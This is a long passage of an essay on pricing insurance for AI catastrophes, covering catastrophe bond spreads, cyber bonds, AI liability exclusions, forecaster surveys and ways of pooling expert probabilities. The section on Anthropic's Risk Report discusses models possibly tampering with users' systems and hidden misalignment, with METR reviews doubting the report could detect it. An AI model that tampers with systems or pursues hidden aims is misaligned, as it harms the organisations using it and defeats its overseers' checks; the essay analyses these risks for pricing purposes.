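| Bonds | Average expected loss | Average spread | Spread divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 bonds, 1997–2000 | 0.91% | 4.95% | 5.4 |
| The five of these with an expected loss above 2% | 2.94% | 9.00% | 3.1 |
| New bonds, second quarter of 2026 | 2.89% | 6.63% | 2.3 |

For bonds with an expected loss of about 2.9%, the multiple has fallen from 3.1 to 2.3. Most of the apparent fall from 9.09 comes from the averaging method and from newer bonds covering more likely losses.

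Multiples also move a lot within a few years. The second-quarter average was 2.23 in 2021, 4.82 in 2023, 3.14 in 2025 and 2.29 in 2026. Spreads kept falling after that, in October (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*) and in November, apart from a slight rise in the last week (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*).

### The case for ambiguity

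Bantwal and Kunreuther (2000), in *A Cat Bond Premium Puzzle?*, asked why investors weren't keener on catastrophe bonds. They simulated Miami-area hurricane losses for hypothetical bonds and compared the bonds with high-yield corporate debt. The catastrophe bonds had a much better Sharpe ratio (the return above the risk-free rate divided by how much returns vary) and were unlikely to fall in value just because the stock market did.

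Bantwal and Kunreuther suggest that investment managers may dislike ambiguity, or feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They also give a more ordinary reason: managers have to spend time and money learning how the bonds work. That might not be worthwhile for a small purchase. If so, part of the high spread compensates investors for this cost, and that part would fall if issuers standardised their terms.

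Zhu turns ambiguity aversion into a pricing formula. The investor in the model trusts the modelled damage from a disaster but doubts its modelled frequency. The investor therefore considers higher frequencies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and prices the bond on the worst case after allowing for that penalty. For rare disasters the result is roughly:

loss multiple = e^β

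Here β measures the investor's aversion to ambiguity. If β is 0 the multiple is 1, and if β is 2 it is about 7.4. One value of β can't fit all the bonds, since multiples are higher for rarer losses, so Zhu lets β rise as the expected loss falls. The reasoning is that there is less historical evidence about rarer events. After removing 10% of each spread for expenses, the best fit to the 1997–2000 bonds is:

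e^β = 0.2163 × (expected loss)^−0.6728

The expected loss is a fraction here, so 1% is 0.01 and the multiple is 4.8.

Zhu then tested the formula on the 2000–2003 bonds without refitting it. For an expected loss of 0.02%, the formula gives a multiple of 67, and the two bonds with that expected loss had multiples of 61 and 68 after expenses. The formula is less accurate for more likely losses. For an expected loss of 4.86%, it gives 1.7, while the three bonds at that level had multiples of about 2.8.

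The match for rare losses is impressive, but it doesn't show that ambiguity is the cause, because nothing in the data measures ambiguity. Zhu assumes that investors need no ordinary reward for catastrophe risk because it is unrelated to the rest of the market, so the whole margin after expenses counts as ambiguity aversion by definition. An economist who believed that capital was scarce could fit the same curve and call it the cost of capital. The test shows only that prices followed a similar pattern in two periods.

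The choice of curve also matters a great deal outside the range of the data. For an expected loss of one in a million a year, Zhu's formula gives a spread of 0.24%, about 2,400 times the expected loss. Bodoff and Gan's line for US wind gives 3.33%, about 33,000 times the expected loss. Both describe real bonds reasonably well, yet their prices for this risk differ by a factor of 14. Many estimates for AI catastrophes are in ranges where bond prices can't show which formula to use.

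Bodoff and Gan offer a more limited ambiguity explanation, conjecturing that only the multiplier reflects uncertainty about the expected loss. They point out that the multiplier is similar for wind in the United States and Europe, and lower for earthquakes in both California and Japan, as you might expect if it depended on how well scientists understand each type of disaster. The conjecture is reasonable, but again they have no separate measure of the uncertainty.

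### Scarce specialist capital

The main rival explanation is that catastrophe bonds pay high returns because their owners are poorly diversified. Specialist funds hold most of the bonds, and a bad Florida hurricane could hit a large part of such a fund at once. A broadly diversified investor would barely notice the same hurricane, because the losses would be small compared with the world's financial wealth. If outside investors are slow to supply more money, the specialist funds will demand a high return for risks they already have too much of.

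Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, tested this on bonds from 2003 to 2018. He simulated 500,000 outcomes for each type of disaster and calculated each bond's beta, which measures how strongly its returns move with those of the whole catastrophe bond market. Beta alone explained 71% of the variation in expected returns, defined as the spread, adjusted for the bond's current price, minus the modelled loss and a small interest-rate correction.

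One of Tomunen's examples is a bond covering Pacific hurricanes. Considered on its own, it was the riskiest of five bonds, but it had the lowest beta because few other bonds covered that risk. A low margin on such a bond would be hard to explain with a theory based on the bond's own risk.

The 71% slightly overstates the model's fit because it pools all the years, and changes in the average return from year to year fit the model almost automatically. Within a single year and type of disaster, the figure is 63%, which is still high for a model with one factor. In Tomunen's stricter test, the extra return for a higher beta was generally smaller than the theory predicts, possibly because he had to estimate the betas from limited information about what each bond covered.

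Changes over time also favour the capital explanation. Tomunen found that the reward for bearing disaster risk jumped after the disasters of 2005 and 2008, when funds had lost money, but barely moved after the record losses of 2017, when funds quickly raised more. The recent fall in multiples also fits this explanation. Investors bought a record $11.3 billion of new bonds in the second quarter of 2026, and multiples were lower than in the three previous years at every level of expected loss. The rating agency AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026) also describes record capacity alongside falling multiples. Scientists' uncertainty about hurricanes is unlikely to have halved between 2023 and 2026, but the supply of money can easily change that fast.

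However, scarce capital does not easily explain Bodoff and Gan's multipliers. A European storm does much less damage to a typical fund than a Florida hurricane, so if scarce capital explained the margins, they should rise more slowly with expected loss on European wind bonds. The multipliers are almost the same, at 2.49 and 2.40. Tomunen's introduction also does not list ambiguity aversion among the alternatives he examined. His result is good evidence that scarce capital matters, but it does not rule out an ambiguity load as well.

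### Correlation and illiquidity

Tomunen found almost no connection between the returns on catastrophe bonds and those on shares and corporate debt. If the bonds tended to lose value along with those assets, investors might want a high return for holding them. Shares, high-yield bonds, mortgage securities and a currency strategy each explained no more than 3% of the variation in the monthly returns of catastrophe bond funds. In 66 years of data from 13 rich countries, he also found no clear effect of natural disasters on national income, consumption, house prices or share prices. But only 17 of the disasters were large, so he could have missed a moderate effect.

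This evidence is about natural disasters and doesn't apply to AI. An AI failure that disabled payment systems could also make share prices crash, and investors would want to be paid for taking that risk even if they knew its exact probability.

Catastrophe bonds are also hard to sell quickly, which can justify a higher return. Tomunen measured this using trading frequency, issue size and several other indicators. Bonds that traded more had somewhat lower expected returns, but these measures explained little beyond what beta already explained. Illiquidity probably accounts for some of the average spread but not much of the difference in spreads between bonds.

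### Distrust of the loss models

Investors may also believe that the modelled losses are too low. Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos studied bond premiums around Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the financial crisis, and they attribute part of the increase after Katrina to this kind of distrust. Such distrust is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion, but it raises investors' estimate of the expected loss, as the averaging in the surveys does.

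Small doubts of this kind can produce the high multiples on rare losses. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that the modellers have missed something that adds 2 percentage points to a bond's expected loss. That doubt adds 0.2 points to the investors' own estimate of the expected loss, which raises a published figure of 3% by about 7% but triples one of 0.1%. Multiples calculated from the published figures would then rise steeply for rare losses, even though these investors are indifferent to ambiguity.

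Tomunen tested whether distrust of the models could explain the entire margin. The models predicted that someone who put $1,000 a year into a mix of single-disaster bonds would lose $198 between 2003 and 2019, but the actual loss was $168. If the spreads had equalled the true expected losses, the chance of losing so little would have been 2.4%, so investors were almost certainly earning more than they needed to cover their losses.

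But the test can't rule out a smaller bias. Adding 0.2 percentage points a year would have raised the expected loss over the period from $198 to about $230, which is also compatible with the actual loss of $168. Tomunen calculates that it would take another 289 years of data to detect a bias of half a percentage point, which would be enormous for very remote risks.

Bodoff and Gan's results for 2006 and 2007, when prices were high after Katrina, give little support to the idea that the hurricane mainly taught investors to distrust hurricane models. If the multiplier reflects distrust of the models, you would expect Katrina to have raised it for wind. It stayed at about 2.3, while the earthquake multiplier rose from 1.60 to 1.87. The extra constant for the most heavily insured risks rose from 1.28 to 2.31 points, which looks more like a shortage of capital. The evidence is weak, because it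 comes from only 43 bonds and a missed scenario like the one above would also raise the constant.

### Cyber bonds

Bonds that cover large cyberattacks are probably the best market evidence that investors charge for ambiguity. The funds that buy hurricane bonds can buy these too, but the risk is newer and the models have much less history behind them. Cyber bonds are expensive to issue, although they should be cheap if scarce capital is all that matters, since the funds own few of them and a hurricane is unlikely to cause a cyberattack.

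Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* gives figures for the insurer Beazley. Its 2024 bonds paid an average spread of 12.25% for an expected loss of 1.15%, with an average multiple of 10.71. Its next bonds, in late 2025, paid a spread of 8.83% for an expected loss of 1.39%, with a multiple of 6.84. The average multiple across the whole catastrophe bond market that quarter was 2.44.

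Comparing the multiples of 6.84 and 2.44 exaggerates the gap, because most other bonds cover losses that are more likely. But new bonds with spreads between 3% and 5% in the second quarter of 2026 had expected losses of roughly 1.6% and averaged a multiple of only 2.47. At a multiple of 2.5, Beazley's late 2025 bonds would have paid about 3.5% instead of 8.83%. So investors seem to have received about 5 extra percentage points a year because the risk was cyber.

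Gallagher Securities said that this "innovation premium" had disappeared, but it arranges such bonds and so has a reason to encourage insurers to issue them, and the prices don't support its claim. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports a more cautious view from AM Best, which suggested that multiples might have fallen because Beazley and Chubb, the other insurer involved, had told investors more about their cyber policies and how they modelled them. Chubb's multiple fell from 6.7 to 5.4, even though its newer bond covers the total of several losses over a year, a feature AM Best would have expected to raise the multiple.

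If better information lowered the price, an ambiguity load could explain the fall, but so could Bantwal and Kunreuther's cost of learning. Investors may also have suspected that the modelled losses were too low and then changed their minds. A severe cyberattack might lower share prices too, which would justify some extra return. Money was also flowing into catastrophe bonds generally, so part of the fall was unrelated to cyber risk.

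The sample is also tiny. In late 2025, investors held $1.235 billion of the widely traded cyber bonds, from a handful of deals. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reports that insurers had issued no more of these bonds by September 2026 because ordinary reinsurance was cheaper.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The best test would compare bonds with the same average expected loss but different amounts of disagreement between models. Suppose two bonds cover US hurricanes, are issued in the same month and are equally easy to sell. Two modelling firms estimate the first bond's expected loss at 0.9% and 1.1%, and the second's at 0.3% and 1.7%, so both average 1%. A higher spread on the second bond would be evidence of an ambiguity load.

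Bonds suit this test better than ordinary insurance policies because investors have already put up the full amount, so disagreement between the models doesn't require them to hold more capital against the bond. A fund manager could still worry that one modelling error would affect many of the fund's bonds, so the researchers would need to control for each bond's beta.

Artemis reports, citing the fund manager Plenum, that the models of AIR Worldwide and Moody's RMS can give different expected losses, which affects how risky a fund looks. The data to measure this disagreement may exist, since large funds that run both models could compare them for every bond they hold. But insurers choose which modelling firm to hire. If they tend to choose the one with the lower estimate, bonds with more disagreement will also have published expected losses further below the average of the two models. A researcher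 who used only the published figure would mistake this bias for an ambiguity load.

Zhu, Tomunen, and Bodoff and Gan all used one modelled loss for each bond, so none ran this test. Researchers could also track bond prices when a firm updates its model. Tomunen notes that some updates have changed expected losses enough for rating agencies to revise their ratings. If an update moved one firm's estimate towards another's without changing the average, any fall in the spread would be hard to explain except by ambiguity.

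### State funds for storage tanks

Kunreuther and colleagues included a leaking storage tank in their survey of underwriters, and they also looked at real prices for that risk. The premiums implied by state-run funds were about 10% of those charged by commercial insurers. One interpretation is that the commercial insurers were adding a very large load for ambiguity and the state funds weren't.

Subsidies make that conclusion unreliable. American states have financed many of these funds partly through fuel taxes, so the charge to a tank owner need not cover the expected claims. If a fund charged 20% of the expected loss and an insurer charged twice the expected loss, the fund's price would be 10% of the insurer's, yet expenses and capital might explain the insurer's loss multiple of 2. A state can also raise money after a disaster, so it needs less capital in advance.

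You would need the expected claims of both groups of tanks, the fund's total income including taxes, and policies with the same limits and deductibles to learn anything about ambiguity from the comparison. If insurers insisted on inspections, owners of old tanks may also have preferred the state funds, and the two prices would then be for different risks.

### When insurers refuse

Market prices leave out refusals, just as the survey averages did. Real insurers can refuse a risk by excluding it from their policies.

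This is already happening with AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. One removes cover for injury and property damage, while a narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

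Before such an exclusion, a business whose policy didn't mention AI may have had some AI cover without paying a separate price for it. The exclusion removes that cover without setting a price for it. An exclusion is also weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. An insurer might want one because a faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, because customers know more than the insurer does about how they use AI, or because it wants to sell AI cover separately.

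A lack of demand doesn't seem to be the problem. The Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, published a survey in 2025 of 600 people who buy insurance for businesses. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. That 10% is relative to an existing premium, so we can't convert it into a loss multiple without knowing that premium, the limit of the cover and the expected loss.

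Specialist insurers sell policies against faulty AI output, but they generally quote prices privately. Even a published price would be little evidence of catastrophe risk if the policy paid at most a few million dollars. The insurer could charge a high price because small errors are frequent, yet owe only those few million dollars after a disaster that caused billions in damage.

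## Collecting AI catastrophe estimates and making them comparable

Without a claims record or a useful market price, anyone setting a premium has to start from forecasts. Published forecasts of AI catastrophe range from a tiny fraction of 1% to well over 20%, but many differ in the event and period they cover. Some are about human extinction and others about a $100 billion loss. Some run to 2030, others to 2100, and some have no end date.

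### The questions behind the numbers

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1% and 10%.

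Another question was about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5%. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 17 of the other 23 risks.

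Estimates in older surveys were lower. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts in teams and competed for prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The medians for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, they were 0.38% and 3%, but individual answers across both groups ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people.

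Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The question's wording appears in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market on the next survey. The median researcher gave 5% to the worst outcome, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An insurer can't convert that into a yearly probability because the question has no end date.

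Grace and colleagues also asked separate groups differently worded questions. The median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but 10% for human inability to control AI causing the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Either the wording affected the answers or the two groups happened to differ.

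The Delphi figure of 21.5% is at least 60 times the tournament's forecasts for 2030. As Saeri and colleagues point out, the Delphi threshold was a million deaths and the tournament's was about 800 million, so the different definitions could account for most of the gap.

Some disagreement probably remains, though. The experts in the 2026 survey gave the smaller event a 62% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these two medians gives a rough estimate of about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave higher probabilities to at least four of its 24 individual risks, including 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. If the two groups agreed, none of the panel's figures would be above 16%, because any event that kills a million people also kills 50.

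The Delphi figures are means, so a few high answers can pull them up. They may also include harm that accumulates gradually. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any single disaster. An insurer that covers only sudden events would not pay for those losses.

A premium setter also cannot add up the 24 probabilities, because the total would exceed 100% and the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

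### From a century to one year

Most insurance policies last a year. If P is the probability of an event within T years, and the yearly probability p never changes, then:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for the 78 years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100. That makes the annual probability p = 1 − 0.88^(1/78), or 0.16%. Dividing 12% by 78 gives nearly the same answer, but division understates the annual probability when the total is large. For a 62% chance over the 24.5 years to the end of 2050, division gives 2.5% a year and the formula gives 3.9%.

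The assumption that p never changes is doubtful, because AI systems and safeguards are both changing quickly. Forecasts for several dates provide a check on this assumption. The table applies the formula to each period separately, using forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Median forecast | Yearly, to 2030 | Yearly, 2031–2050 | Yearly, 2051–2100 | Constant rate from the 2100 forecast |
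|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.028% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.027% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

An insurer that assumed a constant yearly risk based on the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 would charge more than 20 times what their estimate for the period before 2030 justifies. Applying the same method to the 2026 forecasts for rapid progress would make the premium about a third too low.

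The disagreement is also larger for earlier dates. In 2022, the AI experts' forecast was about six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 35 times for 2030. Forecasts that assume slow progress and those that assume rapid progress also differ most for 2030, by more than twelvefold. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. An insurer selling one-year policies faces the larger disagreement and also has to decide how likely rapid progress is.

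The smaller event is easier to deal with because a constant yearly rate would be roughly right. The 2026 experts' answers imply a yearly probability of about 3% until 2031, 5% for the next four years and 4% after that.

### From the world to one policy

The estimates so far cover harm anywhere from any developer's AI, but an insurer covering one developer needs to know how often that developer's systems will be involved. Market share is a poor guide, because a disaster might need capabilities that only the most advanced models have, and because some of the danger comes from models that no customer uses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff at the AI developer Anthropic were making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than any it had on sale.

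Extinction forecasts are nearly useless for pricing, since nobody would be left to claim or pay. In a disaster that people survive, the insurer owes no more than the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, an insurer that stays solvent pays the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one. To set a premium, the insurer therefore needs the probability of losses at various points below the limit, which few forecasters have estimated. The event in the 2026 survey is the closest match, but it is very broad. One of its thresholds is fifty deaths, which comes to $500 million at an assumed $10 million each, while the other is $100 billion.

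The policy must also cover the cause. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, given rapid progress, at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Even the 10% includes disasters for which no developer would be liable. Military systems were among the causes respondents mentioned most, and insurers usually exclude war. After a cyberattack, a court might blame the attacker, or the company that failed to update its software.

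The trigger for payment determines what a premium setter has to forecast. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes AI catastrophe bonds, considers three triggers. If investors pay only when a court awards damages, the premium setter has to forecast court decisions. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set amount, removes that problem but might pay out when little harm has occurred. Under the third trigger, investors pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, so nobody has to decide which developer was at fault.

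The next table starts from the 3% yearly probability of the smaller event and applies these conversions to a policy with a $500 million limit. The other percentages are invented, because nobody has good estimates of them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of the event anywhere | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that this developer's AI is involved | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| If so, chance that the policy has to pay | 10% | 40% | 70% |
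| Average payment as a share of the limit | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Expected loss per year | $60,000 | $1.05 million | $4.7 million |

The highest expected loss is almost 80 times the lowest, although all three columns use the same forecast of AI disasters. Disagreement about liability and developers' shares could therefore matter as much to an insurer as disagreement about AI itself. Lawyers and claims specialists may be better placed than AI researchers to narrow the disagreement about liability and shares.

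AI Frontiers assumes a yearly expected loss of 2% of the money invested in its proposed bonds, but doesn't derive the figure. For bonds covering the whole industry, 2% would be about right if two thirds of the events in the 2026 survey triggered full payment. That share seems high for a trigger based on court awards.

### Why forecasters still disagree

Definitions are the easiest source of disagreement to fix. People in the AI industry often quote a "p(doom)", their probability of an AI doomsday, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. A premium setter can avoid this mismatch by giving every forecaster the wording of the policy.

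Forecasters also make different assumptions about safeguards. When Saeri and colleagues told their panel to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Their description was short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. An insurer could write specific safeguards into the contract and ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if the developer complies. It would then need a separate estimate of the chance that the developer doesn't comply.

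Forecasters also disagree about how harm would happen. In the 2026 survey, some respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Some thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others saw nuclear war or a natural pandemic as largely separate dangers. Asking about each route to disaster separately would show where forecasters differ, and evidence might settle some of those differences. For instance, security tests can measure how well an AI system attacks a power company's network.

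The hardest disagreements to resolve come from different priors. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions with the same definitions and dates, but their estimates didn't converge after months of discussion. A 2023 follow-up brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But over the next thousand years, the two groups gave 40% and 30% to AI causing severe harm to humanity, a broader category that includes large falls in population or wellbeing. Part of their disagreement seems to be about when harm will come, which is what matters for a one-year policy.

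Forecasters agree more about smaller events. In 2026 the superforecasters gave the 50-death event a slightly higher probability than the experts did, whereas in 2022 the experts gave the higher probabilities for catastrophes. There may be wide disagreement within each group that the medians don't show, but an insurer pricing a policy with a $500 million limit shouldn't assume that forecasters disagree about its risks as they do about extinction.

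### A "low" rating with weak evidence

Besides surveys, an insurer setting a premium can use what developers publish about their own models. Anthropic put the risk of its models tampering with the systems or decisions of organisations using them at "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment partly on the claim that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely". Someone has to convert phrases like these into probabilities before an insurer can multiply them together.

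Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

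An insurer can think a developer is probably safe and still think its risk assessment was poor, but the quality of the assessment affects the price. Suppose the insurer starts with a 10% chance that the developer is dangerous, with a 1% yearly risk of a loss, and a 90% chance that it is safe, with a 0.01% yearly risk. A good assessment would rate a dangerous developer "low" 10% of the time, and a poor one would do so 70% of the time. Either would rate a safe developer "low" 95% of the time. After a "low" rating from the good assessment, the chance that the developer is dangerous falls to 1.2%, and the average yearly probability of a loss is 0.021%. After the same rating from the poor assessment, the chance is still 7.6% and the average is 0.085%, about four times as high. This increase is part of the expected loss, so it isn't an ambiguity load.

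An insurer also shouldn't treat Anthropic's and METR's estimates as independent. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the rating may also become outdated before the policy ends. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and a developer could introduce several stronger models within a year.

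A second review covered a different danger and had much more access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An insurer would want to know about this possibility before offering to renew a policy at the same price.

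### Costing a scenario

Insurers have some experience of estimating losses from events that have never happened. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which it pays most of the insured losses from an attack above a certain size. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the programme's annual "data call". Treasury officials write a detailed attack scenario, and each insurer estimates what the attack would cost and how much of that the insurer and the government would each pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers.

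In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware to attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash, the types of building affected and an assumption that cloud service returns within a week. Because they are all pricing the same event, differences between their estimates reflect their policies and costing methods. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

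Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. They acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and could set off further disasters, which would make their costs harder to estimate than those of a bomb in one city. But they argue that much of the damage would be of kinds that insurers already estimate, such as damage from cyberattacks or pandemics. They also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001, though that comparison is less reassuring because the government backs the terrorism insurance market. The exercise would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

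The main limitation of a data call like this is that it estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to give less weight to implausible catastrophes, but an insurer can carefully estimate the damage from a scenario without considering how likely it is. Anyone setting a premium would also have to ask forecasters for the probability of the same scenarios. If insurers estimate the damage at $20 billion and forecasters put the yearly probability between 0.1% and 1%, the scenario adds between $20 million and $200 million to the yearly expected loss.

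Forecasters would also need broader events than the insurers do. The probability that a particular plane hits particular buildings in Virginia is practically zero, so each scenario has to represent a class of events, such as any attack that disables a major cloud provider for several days. The officials would have to choose classes that don't overlap or leave out anything important.

The recent exclusions would also complicate an AI data call, because an insurer that has excluded AI from its policies could truthfully report a loss of zero. Under the terrorism programme, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover, so an attack would produce claims for them to estimate. For an AI data call, insurers would have to estimate what the damage would cost them if the exclusions did not apply.

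## Combining conflicting estimates into one expected loss

Suppose a premium setter has made all the conversions described above, so that every expert is forecasting the probability that a policy has to pay $10 billion in the coming year. Five experts answer 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The panel is invented, but individual forecasts of extinction in the 2022 tournament were spread even more widely.

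Calculating an expected loss requires a single probability, so the premium setter has to combine the five estimates. The result depends heavily on which kind of average the setter uses.

| Pooling method | Pooled probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the five and divide by five) | 2.22% | $222 million |
| Trimmed mean (the same, without the highest and lowest) | 0.37% | $37 million |
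| Geometric mean (multiply the five and take the fifth root) | 0.1% | $10 million |
| Median (the middle estimate) | 0.1% | $10 million |

Even before the premium setter adds any load, the arithmetic mean gives an expected loss 22 times as high as the geometric mean or the median. One expert's estimate of 10% accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean. Without that estimate, the arithmetic mean would be 0.28% and the expected loss would be $28 million.

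### Averaging the probabilities

The argument for the arithmetic mean is that the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Suppose the premium setter believes one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. There is then a one in five chance that claims average $1 billion a year, a one in five chance that they average $100 million, and so on down to $100,000. The average of these five figures is $222 million.

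An insurer that charged $10 million instead would lose an average of $990 million a year if the 10% expert was right, and $90 million if the 1% expert was. It would break even if the middle expert was right. If either of the other two was right, it would make money on average, but less than the $10 million premium each year. Averaged over the five cases, it would lose $212 million a year.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes this argument and adds that the geometric means for separate causes don't sum to the geometric mean for the total. Suppose a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic could cause a loss in a given year, but not both. One expert puts the probability of a cyber loss at 1% and of a pandemic loss at 0.01%, and another says the reverse. Both therefore put the total at 1.01%. But the geometric mean for each cause is 0.1%, so an insurer that pools the causes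 separately will charge for a total of 0.2%, about a fifth of the experts' figure. With arithmetic means, the total is 1.01% whether the insurer pools the estimates for each cause or the experts' totals.

Somebody has to decide how finely to divide the risk, and with geometric averaging that decision can change the price. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a theorem showing that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic averages with fixed weights satisfy two conditions. The first is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, which prevents anyone from changing the event's price by adding other events to the list. The second is that if the experts agree on everything, the pool agrees with them.

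Dietrich and List nevertheless think that arithmetic averaging uses a group's evidence poorly, even though it represents the group's opinions fairly. One of their objections is that the first condition makes little sense for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where the experts' separate views on snow and on wind should also count. That is a good objection if the aim is to write a joint statement for the panel, but an insurer wants to work out its own average claims given what the experts have told it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1974 remark by Morris that applies here: "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information".

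The formula is sound, but the equal weights need to be justified. Using them means assuming a 20% chance that the expert who estimated 10% is right. If the premium setter reduced that chance to 5% and divided the rest equally among the other experts, the expected loss would fall to $76 million. Raising it to 40% would increase the expected loss to $417 million.

The five estimates may not cover every possibility either. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for earthquake models. Analysts weight each model by how strongly they believe it is the right one to use. This works properly only if the models exclude one another and together cover every possibility, but real models often rely on the same recordings of past earthquakes. AI experts also read the same papers, so three similar estimates may be closer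 to one opinion than to three.

### Averaging the log odds

Forecasters who prefer geometric averages usually apply them to odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For rare events, using odds instead of probabilities makes little difference. It changes the panel's pooled probability from 0.1% to 0.102%. Taking the geometric average of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, called log odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this as averaging the experts' evidence, since each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds.

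The main theoretical advantage of the log-odds average is external Bayesianity. If new information reaches everyone, the pooled result is the same whether the update comes before or after the premium setter combines the experts' estimates. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Suppose the five experts' mean is 2.22% and a security test doubles the odds of a catastrophe. The mean becomes 4.08% if the experts update first, but 4.35% if the premium setter updates the old mean. On $10 billion of cover, the order of the steps changes the expected loss by $27 million.

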